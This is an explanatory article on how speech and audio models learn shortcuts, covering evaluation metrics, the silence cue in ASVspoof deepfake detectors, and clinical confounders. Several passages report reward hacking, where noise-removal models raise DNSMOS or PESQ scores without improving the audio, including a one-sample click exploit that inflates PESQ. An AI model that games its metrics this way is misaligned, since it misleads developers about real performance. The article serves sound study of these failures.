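# How speech and audio models learn irrelevant detail, and how researchers match training to the intended task

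## Target tasks, training objectives and irrelevant detail in audio

Speech and audio models are computer programs, nearly all of them neural networks, that take in or produce audio. They transcribe speech, verify callers' identities, label street sounds, flag cloned voices, remove noise and read text aloud. The job developers want a model to do is its *target task*. To train the model, they choose a *training objective*, which is a number that a computer can calculate from the model's output, such as a penalty for each wrongly labelled clip. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise or lower that number.

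A model can do well on its training objective without learning the target task. Suppose every café recording in a training collection comes from one phone and every park recording from another. A network that learns to recognise the phones will label all of these recordings correctly, but it will mislabel a park recording made with the café phone. The sound of the phone is *irrelevant detail*, information in the recording that the target task does not depend on. A *shortcut* is a rule that uses such detail and works on the training and test data, but fails where the detail no longer correlates with the label.

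An older name for this is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Germany that answered sums by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans was watching the questioner's posture, which changed slightly as the taps reached the right number.

### How a recording reaches a model

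A microphone records sound as a series of air pressure measurements, called samples. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, ten seconds of sound is a list of 160,000 numbers, the *waveform*. Some models take in the waveform directly. Others start from a *spectrogram*, which gives the strength of each frequency from moment to moment. Software makes a spectrogram by cutting the waveform into short overlapping windows and splitting each window into frequencies. *The PESQetarian* (de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues, 2024), a study of noise removal, used windows of 510 samples (about 32 milliseconds) and began a new one every 128 samples, which turns each second of sound into about 125 columns of 256 frequency values.

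Neither a waveform nor a spectrogram separates the words from everything else in a recording. Written text comes in words and letters, but *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Mohamed, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that speech is a continuous signal with no marked boundaries and no predefined vocabulary. So a network first converts the waveform or spectrogram into a *representation*, a list of numbers for each short stretch of audio, which later stages use as their input. Those stages cannot recover information the representation drops, such as the speaker's accent, and they can base their decisions on irrelevant detail it keeps, such as the hum of a refrigerator.

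A model can retain much more from a speech recording than the words. Mohamed and colleagues list the speaker's identity, style and emotion, the surrounding noise, and the noise of the communication channel. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, add age, gender, health, ethnic and geographical origin, and social and economic status, all of which a voice can reveal. A recording also contains the echo of the room, the microphone's effect on the sound, traces of any compression, and any silence before the person starts speaking.

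### Relevance depends on the task

Which details of a recording are irrelevant depends on the task. If a woman is recorded telling her bank to close her savings account, a transcription system should produce the same text as it would for any other speaker. A speaker verification system, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person, should use her voice and ignore her words. A system that passes angry callers to a manager needs her tone, but not her words or identity. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of shortcut learning across machine learning, defines a correlation as spurious when it links the answer to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. The same correlation may therefore be spurious for one task and useful for another.

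Two scores make the point measurable. Transcription has the *word error rate* (WER), which compares a system's output with a *reference transcript*, the text that counts as correct:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{N_\text{sub} + N_\text{del} + N_\text{ins}}{N_\text{ref}}$$

The numerator is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and the denominator is the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "please close my savings account today" and the system writes "please closed my account today now", it has substituted "closed" for "close", deleted "savings" and inserted "now". That is three errors for six reference words, so the WER is 50%. The WER can exceed 100% if the system inserts enough words.

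Speaker verification, like deepfake detection, usually has the *equal error rate* (EER). The system gives each pair of recordings a similarity score and accepts every pair above some threshold $\theta$. A low threshold lets impostors in (false acceptances), a high one turns real customers away (false rejections), and the EER is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equally frequent:

$$\text{EER} = P_\text{fa}(\theta_\text{EER}) = P_\text{miss}(\theta_\text{EER})$$

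Suppose a system gives five same-speaker pairs scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five different-speaker pairs scores of 0.65, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 wrongly rejects one same-speaker pair and wrongly accepts one different-speaker pair, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%. Random guessing would give 50%. The EER slightly overstates how well a system would perform in use, because the evaluator picks the threshold using the correct labels, while a bank has to set one in advance.

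The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a contest to disguise voices while keeping the words and the emotion, applied both scores to the same speech. One entry kept only the text: a speech recogniser transcribed each recording, and a speech synthesiser read the transcript in another voice. Tomashenko and colleagues report that the WER rose from 1.85% on the original recordings to 3.75%. The EER rose from 4.6% to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though the organisers had retrained the speaker verifier on speech disguised in the same way. An emotion recogniser choosing among four emotions averaged 30.6% on the entry's output, where guessing would average 25%.

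### Overfitting, shortcuts, domain shift and bad objectives

A model that did well in the laboratory can do badly in use for at least four reasons, which need different remedies. Overfitting is the one people often name.

*Overfitting* in the classical sense means memorising the training items. A large network trained on 300 clips to spot the word "stop" has room to store all of them, and it may get every one right by recognising details of the clip, such as a cough at the end. Those details don't help it with a new clip. The standard precaution is to keep a random part of the data out of training and test on it. This exposes memorisation because the memorised coughs are not in the held-out clips.

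In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained a network to tell five kinds of sound apart. For liquid sounds, they chose only clips in which a woman was also speaking, and no woman spoke in the clips of the other four kinds. The network scored 0.847 on held-out clips of the same sort, but 0.579 on liquid clips without a woman's voice. Giving every clip the same answer would score 0.5. The clips without the voice were no harder, since another network, trained on liquid sounds without the speech, scored 0.829 on both sets. This suggests that the first network had mostly learned a shortcut, which was to detect the woman's voice.

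A random test split cannot show whether a model relies on irrelevant detail that runs through the whole collection. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains why by sorting decision rules into nested sets. Only some possible rules fit the training data. Some of those also fit a random test split, and fewer still, including the intended rule, keep working on data that differ systematically from the training data. A random split catches rules that only memorise the training examples, but it misses rules that rely on correlations specific to the collection, because both parts of the split contain them. If women talk over every liquid clip in the collection, they also talk over every liquid clip in the test set. Collecting more clips in the same way does not help either, and the paper notes that very large datasets still contain many opportunities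 for shortcuts.

*Domain shift* is a change in recording conditions between training and use, and it can hurt a model even if the model has learned no shortcut. *Mic-drop* (2026) trained a network to recognise scenes (the kind of place where a recording was made) using recordings from one device. The network was right 82.5% of the time on new recordings from that device. On five other devices its accuracy fell by 19% on average, and a different network's fell by 34%. The device could not have served as a shortcut, because all the training recordings came from it and so it carried no information about the scene. Accuracy fell because the networks had not been trained on recordings from the other devices.

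*An Entropy-Guided Curriculum Learning Strategy for Data-Efficient Acoustic Scene Classification* (2025) warns that if most recordings of one scene come from a single device, a model may use the device's sound as a shortcut to the scene's label. Both this shortcut and domain shift can lower accuracy on a new device. Telling them apart requires knowing how devices and labels were paired in training, or testing the model on recordings where the pairing is reversed. Unlike domain shift alone, a shortcut would bias the model's errors toward the scene associated with the device. For example, if most café recordings came from one device, the model would tend to label a park recorded on that device as a café.

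A *badly specified objective* causes a different problem, in which the model meets its objective without doing the intended task well. Engineers who build noise-removal systems often use PESQ, a formula standardised in 2001 for telephone networks, which predicts how listeners would rate processed speech by comparing it with the clean original. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of one system, trained with no weight, some weight or more weight on PESQ. The average PESQ score rose with the weight, from 2.91 to 3.56 to 3.73. Twelve audio experts, comparing outputs in pairs without knowing which was which, ranked the versions in the opposite order, with the version trained most heavily on PESQ a distant last.

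Testing on new recordings would not have revealed the problem, because PESQ scores still rose with the weight given to PESQ in training, from 1.85 to 2.32, on a harder and unfamiliar test set. Human listening revealed it, although on the familiar recordings the experts heard little difference between training without PESQ and training with a moderate PESQ weight.

### How irrelevant detail gets in

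Models most often learn irrelevant detail because it correlates with the label. Steinmann and colleagues separate correlations that exist in the world from those created by data collection. Birds sing outdoors, where there is wind, so any representative collection of birdsong will contain wind. A link between cafés and one brand of phone comes only from how the recordings were collected, as does the link between silence and the label in collections of real and faked voices. More careful collecting can remove correlations of this second kind, but someone who wants a bird detector that ignores wind has to counter a correlation that exists in the world.

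A correlation in the training data does not always become a shortcut. When Bolaños and colleagues paired dogs with ticking clocks in the same way as liquids with women's voices, the network did about as well without the clocks (0.797) as with them (0.791). Researchers only partly understand why some correlations become shortcuts and others don't. Training tends to settle on whatever predicts the label most easily, and Steinmann and colleagues add that a shortcut is more likely when the relevant features are noisier than the irrelevant ones. Geirhos and colleagues point to the usual training objective for classifiers, which does little to make a network keep learning once it has found one simple predictor. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), which studied image classifiers, found that shortcuts caused damage throughout the network, with early layers mostly picking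 up the irrelevant feature and late layers mostly losing the relevant one. If the same is true of audio networks, replacing a single layer will not fix them.

Sometimes the irrelevant detail is in the label. Benchmark transcripts contain mistakes, and a recogniser that reproduces a mistake gets a better word error rate (WER) than one that writes down what the person said, because the mistake is scored as the correct answer.

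Other objectives reward a model for keeping everything. An audio codec, a program that compresses sound and restores it, is typically trained to minimize the difference between its input and output, so errors in the refrigerator hum count as well as errors in the words. Much *self-supervised learning*, in which a model learns from unlabelled audio by predicting one part of a recording from another, also encourages the model to keep such detail. Mohamed and colleagues write that the prediction task must be hard enough to force the model to learn abstract representations rather than rely on low-level shortcuts. They also see a limit to any general-purpose design, since speech recognition calls for removing information about the speaker, while speaker recognition calls for removing the words. A model that keeps the hum has made no error, because the hum was relevant to its training objective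 and became irrelevant only when someone used the representation for transcription.

The last route is optimizing a proxy reward too far. Developers now often refine speech models with reinforcement learning, in which an automatic scorer grades the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026) trained a noise-removal model this way, using as its scorer DNSMOS, a network that predicts listeners' ratings. The predicted rating rose from about 3.36 to 3.59, an increase the paper calls implausible and attributes to *reward hacking*, which means raising a reward in ways its designers did not intend. The paper reports that rewarding a mixture of three scores eased the problem, but the gains it cites as evidence are in those same three scores.

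Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, also tested their noise-removal model on scores that were not part of its reward and so could serve as a check on it. The model's reward, another predicted rating, rose by 0.263. Its PESQ fell by 0.226, and its signal-to-distortion ratio, which measures how closely the output follows the clean speech, fell by 6.1 decibels. They ran no listening test, and the PESQ figure varied a good deal between training runs, so the fall in signal-to-distortion ratio is stronger evidence.

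In the *PESQetarian* experiments, de Oliveira and colleagues trained one model only on PESQ, an automated measure of speech quality. Its output scored 3.82, against 1.97 for the untreated noisy recordings, but ten audio experts rated it below those recordings. They trained another model to raise PESQ while distorting the speech as much as possible, and it learned to add a very loud click at the start. The researchers then tested the click alone by overwriting the first sample of each noisy recording with the number 666. This raised PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46 without removing any noise, a score that would have ranked fourth on the public leaderboard at the time.

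The trick works because PESQ first matches the loudness of the two recordings, which it estimates from their total power. A click of one enormous sample dominates that total, so the estimated speech level is wrong and PESQ badly underestimates how much the noisy recording differs from the clean one. The click itself adds no penalty because the analysis window multiplies the first sample by zero.

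### Two ways to look for a shortcut

A *partial-input test* gives a model only part of the input, which should not be enough to answer correctly. Geirhos and colleagues cite models that answered questions about a film without being shown it. In audio, a detector that should judge the voice might receive only the silence around a sentence, or a model might receive the text of a question about a recording without the recording. A score well above guessing proves that this part of the input contains information about the answers. It does not prove that a model given the full input relies on that information, and a score at the level of guessing rules out such information only in the part tested.

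An *intervention* changes one property of a recording while holding the correct answer fixed. Pfungst's blinders did the equivalent by blocking the horse's view of the questioner without changing the sum. Steinmann and colleagues describe two examples from audio. In work on voice spoofing, Chettri added and removed artefacts that should have been irrelevant to whether a voice was genuine. Sturm tested music classifiers with what he called irrelevant transformations, such as slight equalisation, which does not change whether a piece is a waltz. If the output changes, the model depends on the property. This is evidence about the trained model itself, which a partial-input test does not always provide.

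However, the edit has to be clean. When Bolaños and colleagues blanked out most of each applause clip and had other models describe the rest, several reported a beep. Many of the clips had background music, which can sound like a beep when it is cut off abruptly. A classifier that does worse on audio edited this way may be reacting to the cut, so a careful experimenter also makes an equally rough cut where it removes nothing relevant to the task, and compares the results.

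## How silence became the decision rule in voice deepfake detection

A voice deepfake detector scores how likely it is that a real person spoke the words in a recording. Its target task is to catch synthetic speech, including speech from synthesisers its developers have never encountered. Much of the research uses data from ASVspoof, a series of public contests, and especially the part of the 2019 edition that covers computer-generated speech (ASVspoof 2019 from here on). *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (Elabid and Arar, 2026) reports that the training set holds 2,580 genuine clips and 22,800 fakes from six systems, while the test set holds 7,355 genuine clips and 63,882 fakes from thirteen systems, eleven of which do not appear in training. The best detectors reached an equal error rate (EER) of around 1% on the test set, which looked like strong evidence that they could recognise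 unfamiliar fakes.

In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to detect deepfakes from only the length of the silence before the speech began. It reached an equal error rate (EER) of 15.1% on the test set, where guessing would give 50%.

### Why the genuine clips had more silence

The genuine clips come from VCTK, a collection of English speech. According to *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), the paper that introduced the contest data, VCTK's makers recorded it in a hemi-anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb echoes. Recording usually starts a moment before the speaker does, so a genuine clip tends to open with near-silence. In the test set, Elabid and Arar measured a median of 0.77 seconds of silence before genuine speech and 0.05 seconds before fake speech.

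The fakes lack this silence because engineers who build text-to-speech systems, which read written text aloud, usually trim it from their training recordings. Müller and colleagues explain that they do this because pauses of arbitrary length make training harder. A synthesiser trained on trimmed recordings starts speaking at once. Voice conversion systems take a real recording and change whose voice it is, so the original pauses survive.

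Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, tested how well the proportion of silence in a clip separates genuine speech from fakes without a detector. Genuine clips in ASVspoof 2019 are about 40% silence on average, counting pauses between words. Using each clip's proportion of silence as its score gave an equal error rate (EER) of 0.39% against fakes from one system built on Tacotron 2, a widely used text-to-speech network. Against the three voice conversion systems in the test set, the EER was 46% to 47%, barely better than guessing.

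### What happened when researchers removed the silence

The duration-only network was a partial-input test, so it could not show whether a detector that receives the whole recording relies on silence. To find out, Müller and colleagues trimmed the silence from both ends of the clips. An LSTM, a type of network that processes a recording in time order, had an EER of 7.35% on the original test clips and 35.32% on the trimmed ones. An LSTM trained on trimmed clips still had an EER of 27.28% on trimmed test clips.

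They also trained RawNet2, an official baseline detector for the 2021 contest. Its EER was 3.6% with the original training clips and 15.5% with trimmed ones. This result is harder to interpret because the description doesn't make clear whether the test clips were trimmed too, as Elabid and Arar point out. In another experiment, Müller and colleagues gave three networks random 2.4-second slices of untrimmed clips, so that the opening silence was often missing. The networks' EERs had been between 5.9% and 8.3% with whole clips, but were all at least 19% with the slices. Adding the duration of the silence as an extra input did not improve the results, presumably because the networks had already extracted it.

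If a detector does badly when only the test clips are trimmed, it may have relied on silence, or trimmed clips may be unfamiliar to it in some other way. To separate these explanations, Elabid and Arar tested all four combinations of trimmed and untrimmed training and test audio. They used WavLM, a network pretrained on 960 hours of speech by self-supervised learning. They kept its parameters fixed and trained a small classifier on the output of one of its twelve layers at a time. The table gives the EERs for layer 4 on ASVspoof 2019 and on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and faked recordings of public figures.

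| Training clips | Test clips | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | Untrimmed | 1.48% | 18.26% |
| Untrimmed | Trimmed | 7.75% | 17.63% |
| Trimmed | Untrimmed | 5.37% | 16.93% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 5.99% | 15.08% |

On ASVspoof 2019, the classifier trained with silence did 6.3 percentage points worse when the test clips had no silence. The classifier trained without silence scored about the same either way, so trimmed clips are not especially hard for a model that doesn't rely on silence. Across all layers, trimming the test clips worsened results by 6.3 to 19.9 points for classifiers trained with silence, compared with 0.1 to 4.1 points for those trained without it.

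The silence cue is reversed on In-the-Wild, where the median silence before speech is zero in genuine clips and 0.24 seconds in fake ones. Elabid and Arar trained a simple classifier on ASVspoof 2019 using only measurements of silence, and its EER on In-the-Wild was between 49% and 58%. The WavLM classifier trained with silence had a much lower EER of 18.26%, which hardly changed when the test clips were trimmed. So it had also learned a good deal about speech, and its low error on ASVspoof 2019 came from combining speech and silence.

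### A formal definition of a shortcut

These experiments concern one cue in one collection. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, wanted a definition that would cover other cues and keep shortcuts apart from domain shift. They start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. A mechanism $M$, either a human vocal tract or a synthesis system, produces the recording $\mathbf{x}$ and determines whether it is genuine or fake, which they write as $S$. Three kinds of property shape the recording:

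- *Synthesis traces*, $Z$, are marks that the method of generation itself leaves in the sound. An example is the phase errors of a vocoder, the component that turns a synthesiser's output into a waveform.
- *Pipeline artefacts*, $C_d$, result from incidental choices in how someone set up the system, such as trimming silence or fixing the loudness.
- *Channel effects*, $C_i$, come from things like telephone compression and have no connection with whether the voice is genuine.

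The detector computes a representation $\hat{Z}$ from the recording and bases its verdict on it. In the ideal case, the representation depends on the synthesis traces alone:

$$\hat{Z} \perp (C_d, C_i) \mid Z$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Once the synthesis traces are known, the length of the silence and the type of phone line should reveal nothing further about the representation. A detector has a shortcut if two conditions hold together:

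$$C_d \not\perp S \mid \mathcal{D}_\text{train} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{Z} \not\perp C_d \mid Z$$

In words, the artefact correlates with the label in the training data $\mathcal{D}_\text{train}$, and the representation encodes the artefact in addition to the synthesis traces. For ASVspoof 2019, anyone can check the correlation by measuring the silence in the clips, but finding out what the representation encodes requires an experiment on the trained detector.

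The graph separates two ways a bank's detector could fail. One is domain shift, which would occur if the detector was trained on studio recordings and the bank started using it on mobile calls. The phone network changes $C_i$ for honest callers and fraudsters alike, and errors rise because the sound is unfamiliar. The other could occur if fraudsters began leaving a second of silence before their synthetic speech, which changes only $C_d$. A detector with the shortcut would start letting fakes through, but one that ignored silence would be unaffected.

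The condition on the representation has a weakness, because a network can encode information without using it. Elabid and Arar could estimate the length of the opening silence equally well from every layer of WavLM, with an $R^2$ of about 0.74 (1 would be perfect). Yet classifiers that took their input from the same network were much less sensitive to silence when trained on trimmed clips. Rubio and colleagues reduce this problem by examining a representation just before the detector's decision, where encoded information is more likely to affect the result. They also measure how the detector's errors change, which is more direct evidence of reliance.

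### Testing a detector by adding silence

Researchers cannot change the pipeline artefacts in a finished recording in isolation; they can only edit the waveform. Rubio and colleagues argue that this is enough, because a synthesiser leaves its traces when it generates the speech and later editing cannot remake them. An edit can change the artefacts or the channel, or it can hide the traces. If an edit changes an artefact without hiding the traces, a rise in errors suggests that the detector relied on a shortcut.

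Adding silence before or after a sentence comes close to meeting this requirement because it leaves the speech unchanged, but filtering out a band of frequencies alters the speech itself. When the researchers removed everything below 2 kHz from all the test clips, every detector did much worse, including those trained to resist the silence cue. Much of the information in speech lies in that range, so the filter may have removed real evidence of synthesis, and the result doesn't show whether the detectors did worse because they lost that evidence or because they lost irrelevant cues.

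They tested detectors built on XLS-R, another large self-supervised network, using two training recipes. The standard recipe adds random noise and distortion to the training clips. The trimming recipe also removes silence from randomly chosen clips and adds echo, background noise, simulated telephone codecs and masked-out stretches. They trained detectors with each recipe on ASVspoof 2019 alone, and again with more data from ASVspoof 5, the contest's 2024 edition. Then they added four seconds of silence to either the fake test clips alone or all the test clips.

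They measured the damage with a detection cost, a weighted sum of the two kinds of error. The ASVspoof 2019 weights assume that 5% of clips are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine clip. With the usual scaling, the cost is then

$$\text{DCF} = 1.9\,P_\text{miss} + P_\text{fa}$$

where $P_\text{miss}$ is the share of genuine clips the detector rejects and $P_\text{fa}$ is the share of fakes it accepts. A detector that accepts everything has a cost of 1. The researchers fixed the decision threshold on the unaltered clips and reported the relative rise in cost:

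$$\delta = \frac{\text{DCF}_\text{altered} - \text{DCF}_\text{unaltered}}{\text{DCF}_\text{unaltered}}$$

When silence was added before the fakes only, the standard detector's $\delta$ was 63.7 for digital silence and 66.0 for faint noise. With the extra training data, which have the same imbalance in silence, $\delta$ was 15.6 and 18.8. For the detector trained with trimming on ASVspoof 2019 alone, it was 0.49 and 0.42. Rubio and colleagues conclude that trimming stops a detector from relying on the shortcut, and that more data cannot do so if the new data have the same bias.

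However, a relative rise depends on the detector's starting cost. The standard detector's cost on unaltered clips was 0.004, so even a modest number of new errors multiplies it many times over. Multiplying each starting cost by $1 + \delta$ gives the actual costs, shown here for four seconds of digital silence before the speech.

| Detector | Unaltered clips | Silence added to fakes | Silence added to both |
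|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Standard, extra data | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Trimming | 0.203 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Trimming, extra data | 0.261 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

When only the fakes gained silence, the detector that was supposed to have stopped relying on silence had a slightly higher cost than the standard one (0.30 against 0.26). It was already making many errors before the clips were altered. The published starting costs have only three decimal places, so the standard detector's 0.26 could be anything from 0.23 to 0.29, but this barely changes the comparison.

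Part of the original claim still holds. Because the threshold stayed fixed and only the fakes changed, the rise in cost equals the extra share of fakes that got through, about 25 percentage points for the standard detector and 10 for the one trained with trimming. Training with trimming therefore cut the dependence on silence by more than half, whereas the relative figures suggest a reduction of more than a hundredfold. Extra data also did better than Rubio and colleagues suggest. With it, the standard detector let through about 9 percentage points more fakes, similar to the increase for the detector trained with trimming, and its total cost was a third as high.

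Adding silence to both genuine and fake clips shows whether silence made each detector more likely to accept or reject a clip. The standard detector performed almost the same whether or not the genuine clips also gained silence, so its new errors were fakes accepted as genuine, as expected if it used silence as a sign of genuine speech. The detector trained with trimming on ASVspoof 2019 alone did slightly better than on unaltered clips, at 0.18. It accepted more fakes but rejected fewer genuine clips, so silence still made it more likely to classify a clip as genuine.

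The detector trained with both trimming and extra data had the opposite bias, and appears to have learned to treat a long silence as a sign of a fake. Adding silence to the fake clips made it better at catching them, but adding silence to the genuine clips too made it reject about 16 percentage points more of those and doubled its detection cost to 0.52. With faint noise in place of digital silence, the cost reached 0.91, close to that of accepting every clip. These results are hard to reconcile with Rubio and colleagues' statement that detectors trained with trimming are "fully decoupled" from the artefact.

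The four seconds of added silence probably did not push the speech out of range, even though the detectors take in only about four seconds of audio. With silence added to both classes, the standard detector still had a detection cost of only 0.26, which would be very unlikely if the speech had been cut off. Adding silence at the end, which would not displace the speech, also raised its cost, to about 0.18. The trimming recipe differs from the standard one in half a dozen ways, so the results do not show how much of the change comes from the trimming.

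For contrast, Rubio and colleagues looked at telephone codecs, which affect genuine and fake clips alike. The codec used in GSM mobile calls did the most damage, and the relative rise was similar for the standard detector (0.81) and the one trained with trimming (0.68). They interpret this similarity as a sign of domain shift. However, the trimming recipe also included simulated codecs, which weakens the contrast because training on codecs should make a detector more resistant to them. The graph also doesn't imply that domain shift must hurt all detectors equally.

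### Biases planted on purpose

The silence cue in ASVspoof 2019 was accidental, and other accidental differences may have come with it. Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, avoided this uncertainty by introducing biases deliberately. They altered all the training clips of one class, for instance by adding white noise to every fake. In one version of the test, they altered the same class. In another, they altered the other class instead, so that the genuine clips had the noise and the fakes did not.

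A simple statistical detector had an EER of 7.92% on the original data. The EER fell to 0.01% or less when the same class had noise in training and testing, and rose to more than 99.9% when the noise was moved to the other class for testing. The detector had learned to detect the noise, so in the second case it still separated the two groups almost perfectly but gave nearly every clip the wrong label. Shim and colleagues also tested two neural detectors, but their table gives identical error rates for both in every row, which suggests a copying mistake.

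Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, which provides better evidence on neural detectors. In an added condition, they trained the detector on unaltered clips and then altered every test clip, genuine and fake, which produces domain shift without a planted shortcut. The table shows their EERs for AASIST, a neural detector that works directly on the waveform. Where there are two figures, the first is for biases planted in the genuine training clips and the second for biases planted in the fakes.

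| Alteration | Same class in training and test | All test clips, no training clips | Classes swapped in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.22%, 0.01% | 14.71% | 99.82%, 99.95% |
| MP3 compression | 0.88%, 0.52% | 3.71% | 35.96%, 36.03% |
| Silence replaced by zeros | 1.33%, 0.56% | 1.62% | 1.90%, 27.06% |
| Changed loudness | 2.20%, 1.32% | 2.31% | 7.79%, 9.88% |
| μ-law compression | 1.98%, 1.62% | 1.78% | 2.26%, 1.64% |

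The white noise row shows the difference between domain shift and a shortcut more clearly than the codec comparison does. When unfamiliar noise was added to every test clip, the EER was 14.71%. It rose to nearly 100% when the noise had marked one class in training and was added to the other class in testing. Sahidullah and colleagues had also used standard random noise and distortion in training, which did not prevent the shortcut.

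The other rows show that a perfect correlation does not always become a decision rule. In one test, every training clip of one class and none of the other had μ-law compression, an old telephone standard that slightly coarsens the waveform, but the detector hardly used it. When silence was replaced with zeros, the detector relied on the zeros if they marked the fakes in training (27.06% after the swap), but hardly at all if they marked the genuine clips (1.90%). A dataset's makers therefore can't predict the damage from the correlation alone, so they have to train a detector and test it.

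Sahidullah and colleagues also looked for natural biases in the unaltered data by checking whether a clip's properties predicted AASIST's score beyond what its label predicted. The share of silence predicted the scores far better than the estimated noise level did. Genuine clips got more genuine scores when their share of silence was more typical of genuine speech. Among fakes, a share more typical of genuine speech went with less genuine scores, which a simple rule that silence means genuine would not produce. Because this part of the study did not alter the clips, the correlation may reflect other properties that vary with silence.

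### When silence is real evidence

There is a serious objection to treating all silence as irrelevant detail. Müller and colleagues noted that recorded silence contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a synthesiser is unlikely to imitate perfectly. Detecting flaws in that imitation is part of the intended task. They objected to the use of the silence's duration, which depends on how someone trimmed the files.

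Zhang and colleagues tested the objection by blanking out the speech and leaving the silence where it was. Trained and tested on such clips, AASIST had an EER of 11.2%, and a second detector, SENet, had 6.2%. The duration of the silence cannot explain all of this. For one voice conversion system, whose fakes have about as much silence as genuine clips, the proportion of silence alone gave an EER of 46.3%, while SENet had 6.2% and AASIST 7.2%. The detectors must have picked up something in the sound of the silence. In spectrograms, the researchers found that some converted recordings lacked the small mouth noises of a real speaker, such as lips touching, and that others had faint clicks.

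In the causal graph, such flaws belong to $Z$, even though they occur where nobody is speaking. Rubio and colleagues assume that silent stretches contain few or no synthesis traces. Trimming depends on this assumption because it removes any traces in the silence along with the misleading duration, whereas their test with added silence leaves the original silence in place and so does not depend on it.

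Much of what the detectors learned from silence did not carry over to other recordings. Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on ASVspoof 2019 with the silence replaced by zeros, which erased its sound but kept its duration. On data from the 2015 contest, this lowered SENet's EER from 45.1% to 13.2%, but made little difference to AASIST (1.99% before, 2.02% after) or LCNN (15.1% before, 14.4% after). On the 2021 contest's deepfake test set, EER fell by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points for all three. If the sound of silence were a reliable sign of synthesis, erasing it should have made the detectors worse. Possibly it was unreliable because all the genuine training clips were recorded in the same chamber, so a detector could learn what silence sounds like in that one room.

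### Trimming and its costs

Trimming silence is the obvious remedy, but how much it raises the error rate depends on how much of the recording it removes. Zhang and colleagues cut out every silent stretch, including the pauses between words, and retrained their detectors on the rest. EERs on ASVspoof 2019 rose from 1.1% to 20.1% for SENet, from 1.6% to 21.0% for AASIST, and from 6.8% to 26.4% for LCNN. Fakes made with Tacotron 2 were among the hardest to detect. AASIST's EER on one such system rose from 1.2% to 45.6%, so most of its apparent ability to detect that system's fakes had depended on silence.

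Some of that loss may come from damage to the speech. The researchers had classified the audio as speech or silence in 10-millisecond steps. With 30-millisecond steps, which leave more silence in, SENet's EER was 8.7% instead of 20.1%. They took this as a sign that the detectors were using the leftover silence. But very short gaps also occur inside words, such as just before the burst of a "p" or a "t", and the shorter steps may have removed some of them. The organisers of the 2021 contest, who prepared a hidden test set without silence, protected such sounds by counting any gap shorter than 50 milliseconds as speech. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) reports that silence at the ends of a clip was more useful to detectors than the pauses between words. Trimming only the ends should therefore remove most of the shortcut and do less damage to the speech.

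Elabid and Arar trimmed silence only from the ends of clips, and the EER of their layer 4 classifier rose from 1.48% to 5.99%. Some of the cue remained. Trimming stopped at the first sound within 40 decibels of the clip's loudest part, so a brief noise before the speech could end it early. A classifier given only measurements of the leftover silence had an EER of 33% to 36%, better than the 50% expected by chance. Stricter rules removed more audio, and the strictest removed more than half of the median genuine clip, perhaps including breaths and weak consonants.

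Trimming should help on other data. In the six set-ups that Elabid and Arar examined most closely, trimming both training and test clips lowered the EER on In-the-Wild by 2.0 to 4.4 points. With only 54 speakers in each class, those estimates are uncertain by about 5 points either way, and only three of the six improvements were statistically clear. Trimming therefore certainly worsens results on ASVspoof 2019 and probably improves them slightly elsewhere. The trade is still worthwhile for a developer who wants to catch fakes in real use, since part of the lost ASVspoof 2019 score came from measuring silence.

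Changing the data avoids some of these drawbacks. Müller and colleagues suggested adding clips until genuine and fake speech had similar amounts of silence, so that detectors could still use the sound of the silence but not its length. For ASVspoof 5, the contest's organisers changed the source of the recordings. According to *ASVspoof 5* (2024), the speech comes from more than 4,000 speakers recorded outside studios, whereas earlier editions used around 100 speakers in an anechoic chamber, and the fakes include newer and stronger attacks. Rubio and colleagues report that the organisers also trimmed the silence and evened out the loudness in the test data, but left both imbalances in the training data. A detector trained on ASVspoof 5 can therefore still learn the shortcut, though using it no longer improves the detector's score on the contest's own test.

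## Clinical speech classifiers that learn the recording conditions

Clinical speech classifiers estimate from a recording whether the speaker has an illness such as depression, Parkinson's disease or Alzheimer's disease. These illnesses can change how people speak, but a classifier may learn the recording conditions instead of these changes, much as deepfake detectors learned how long the opening silence lasted.

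Suppose a hospital records Alzheimer's patients in a consulting room with a noisy fan, and a university records healthy volunteers in a quiet office. A network trained on these recordings could identify the patients by detecting the fan. The fan is a *confounder*, something other than the illness that correlates with the diagnosis in the data and affects the recording.

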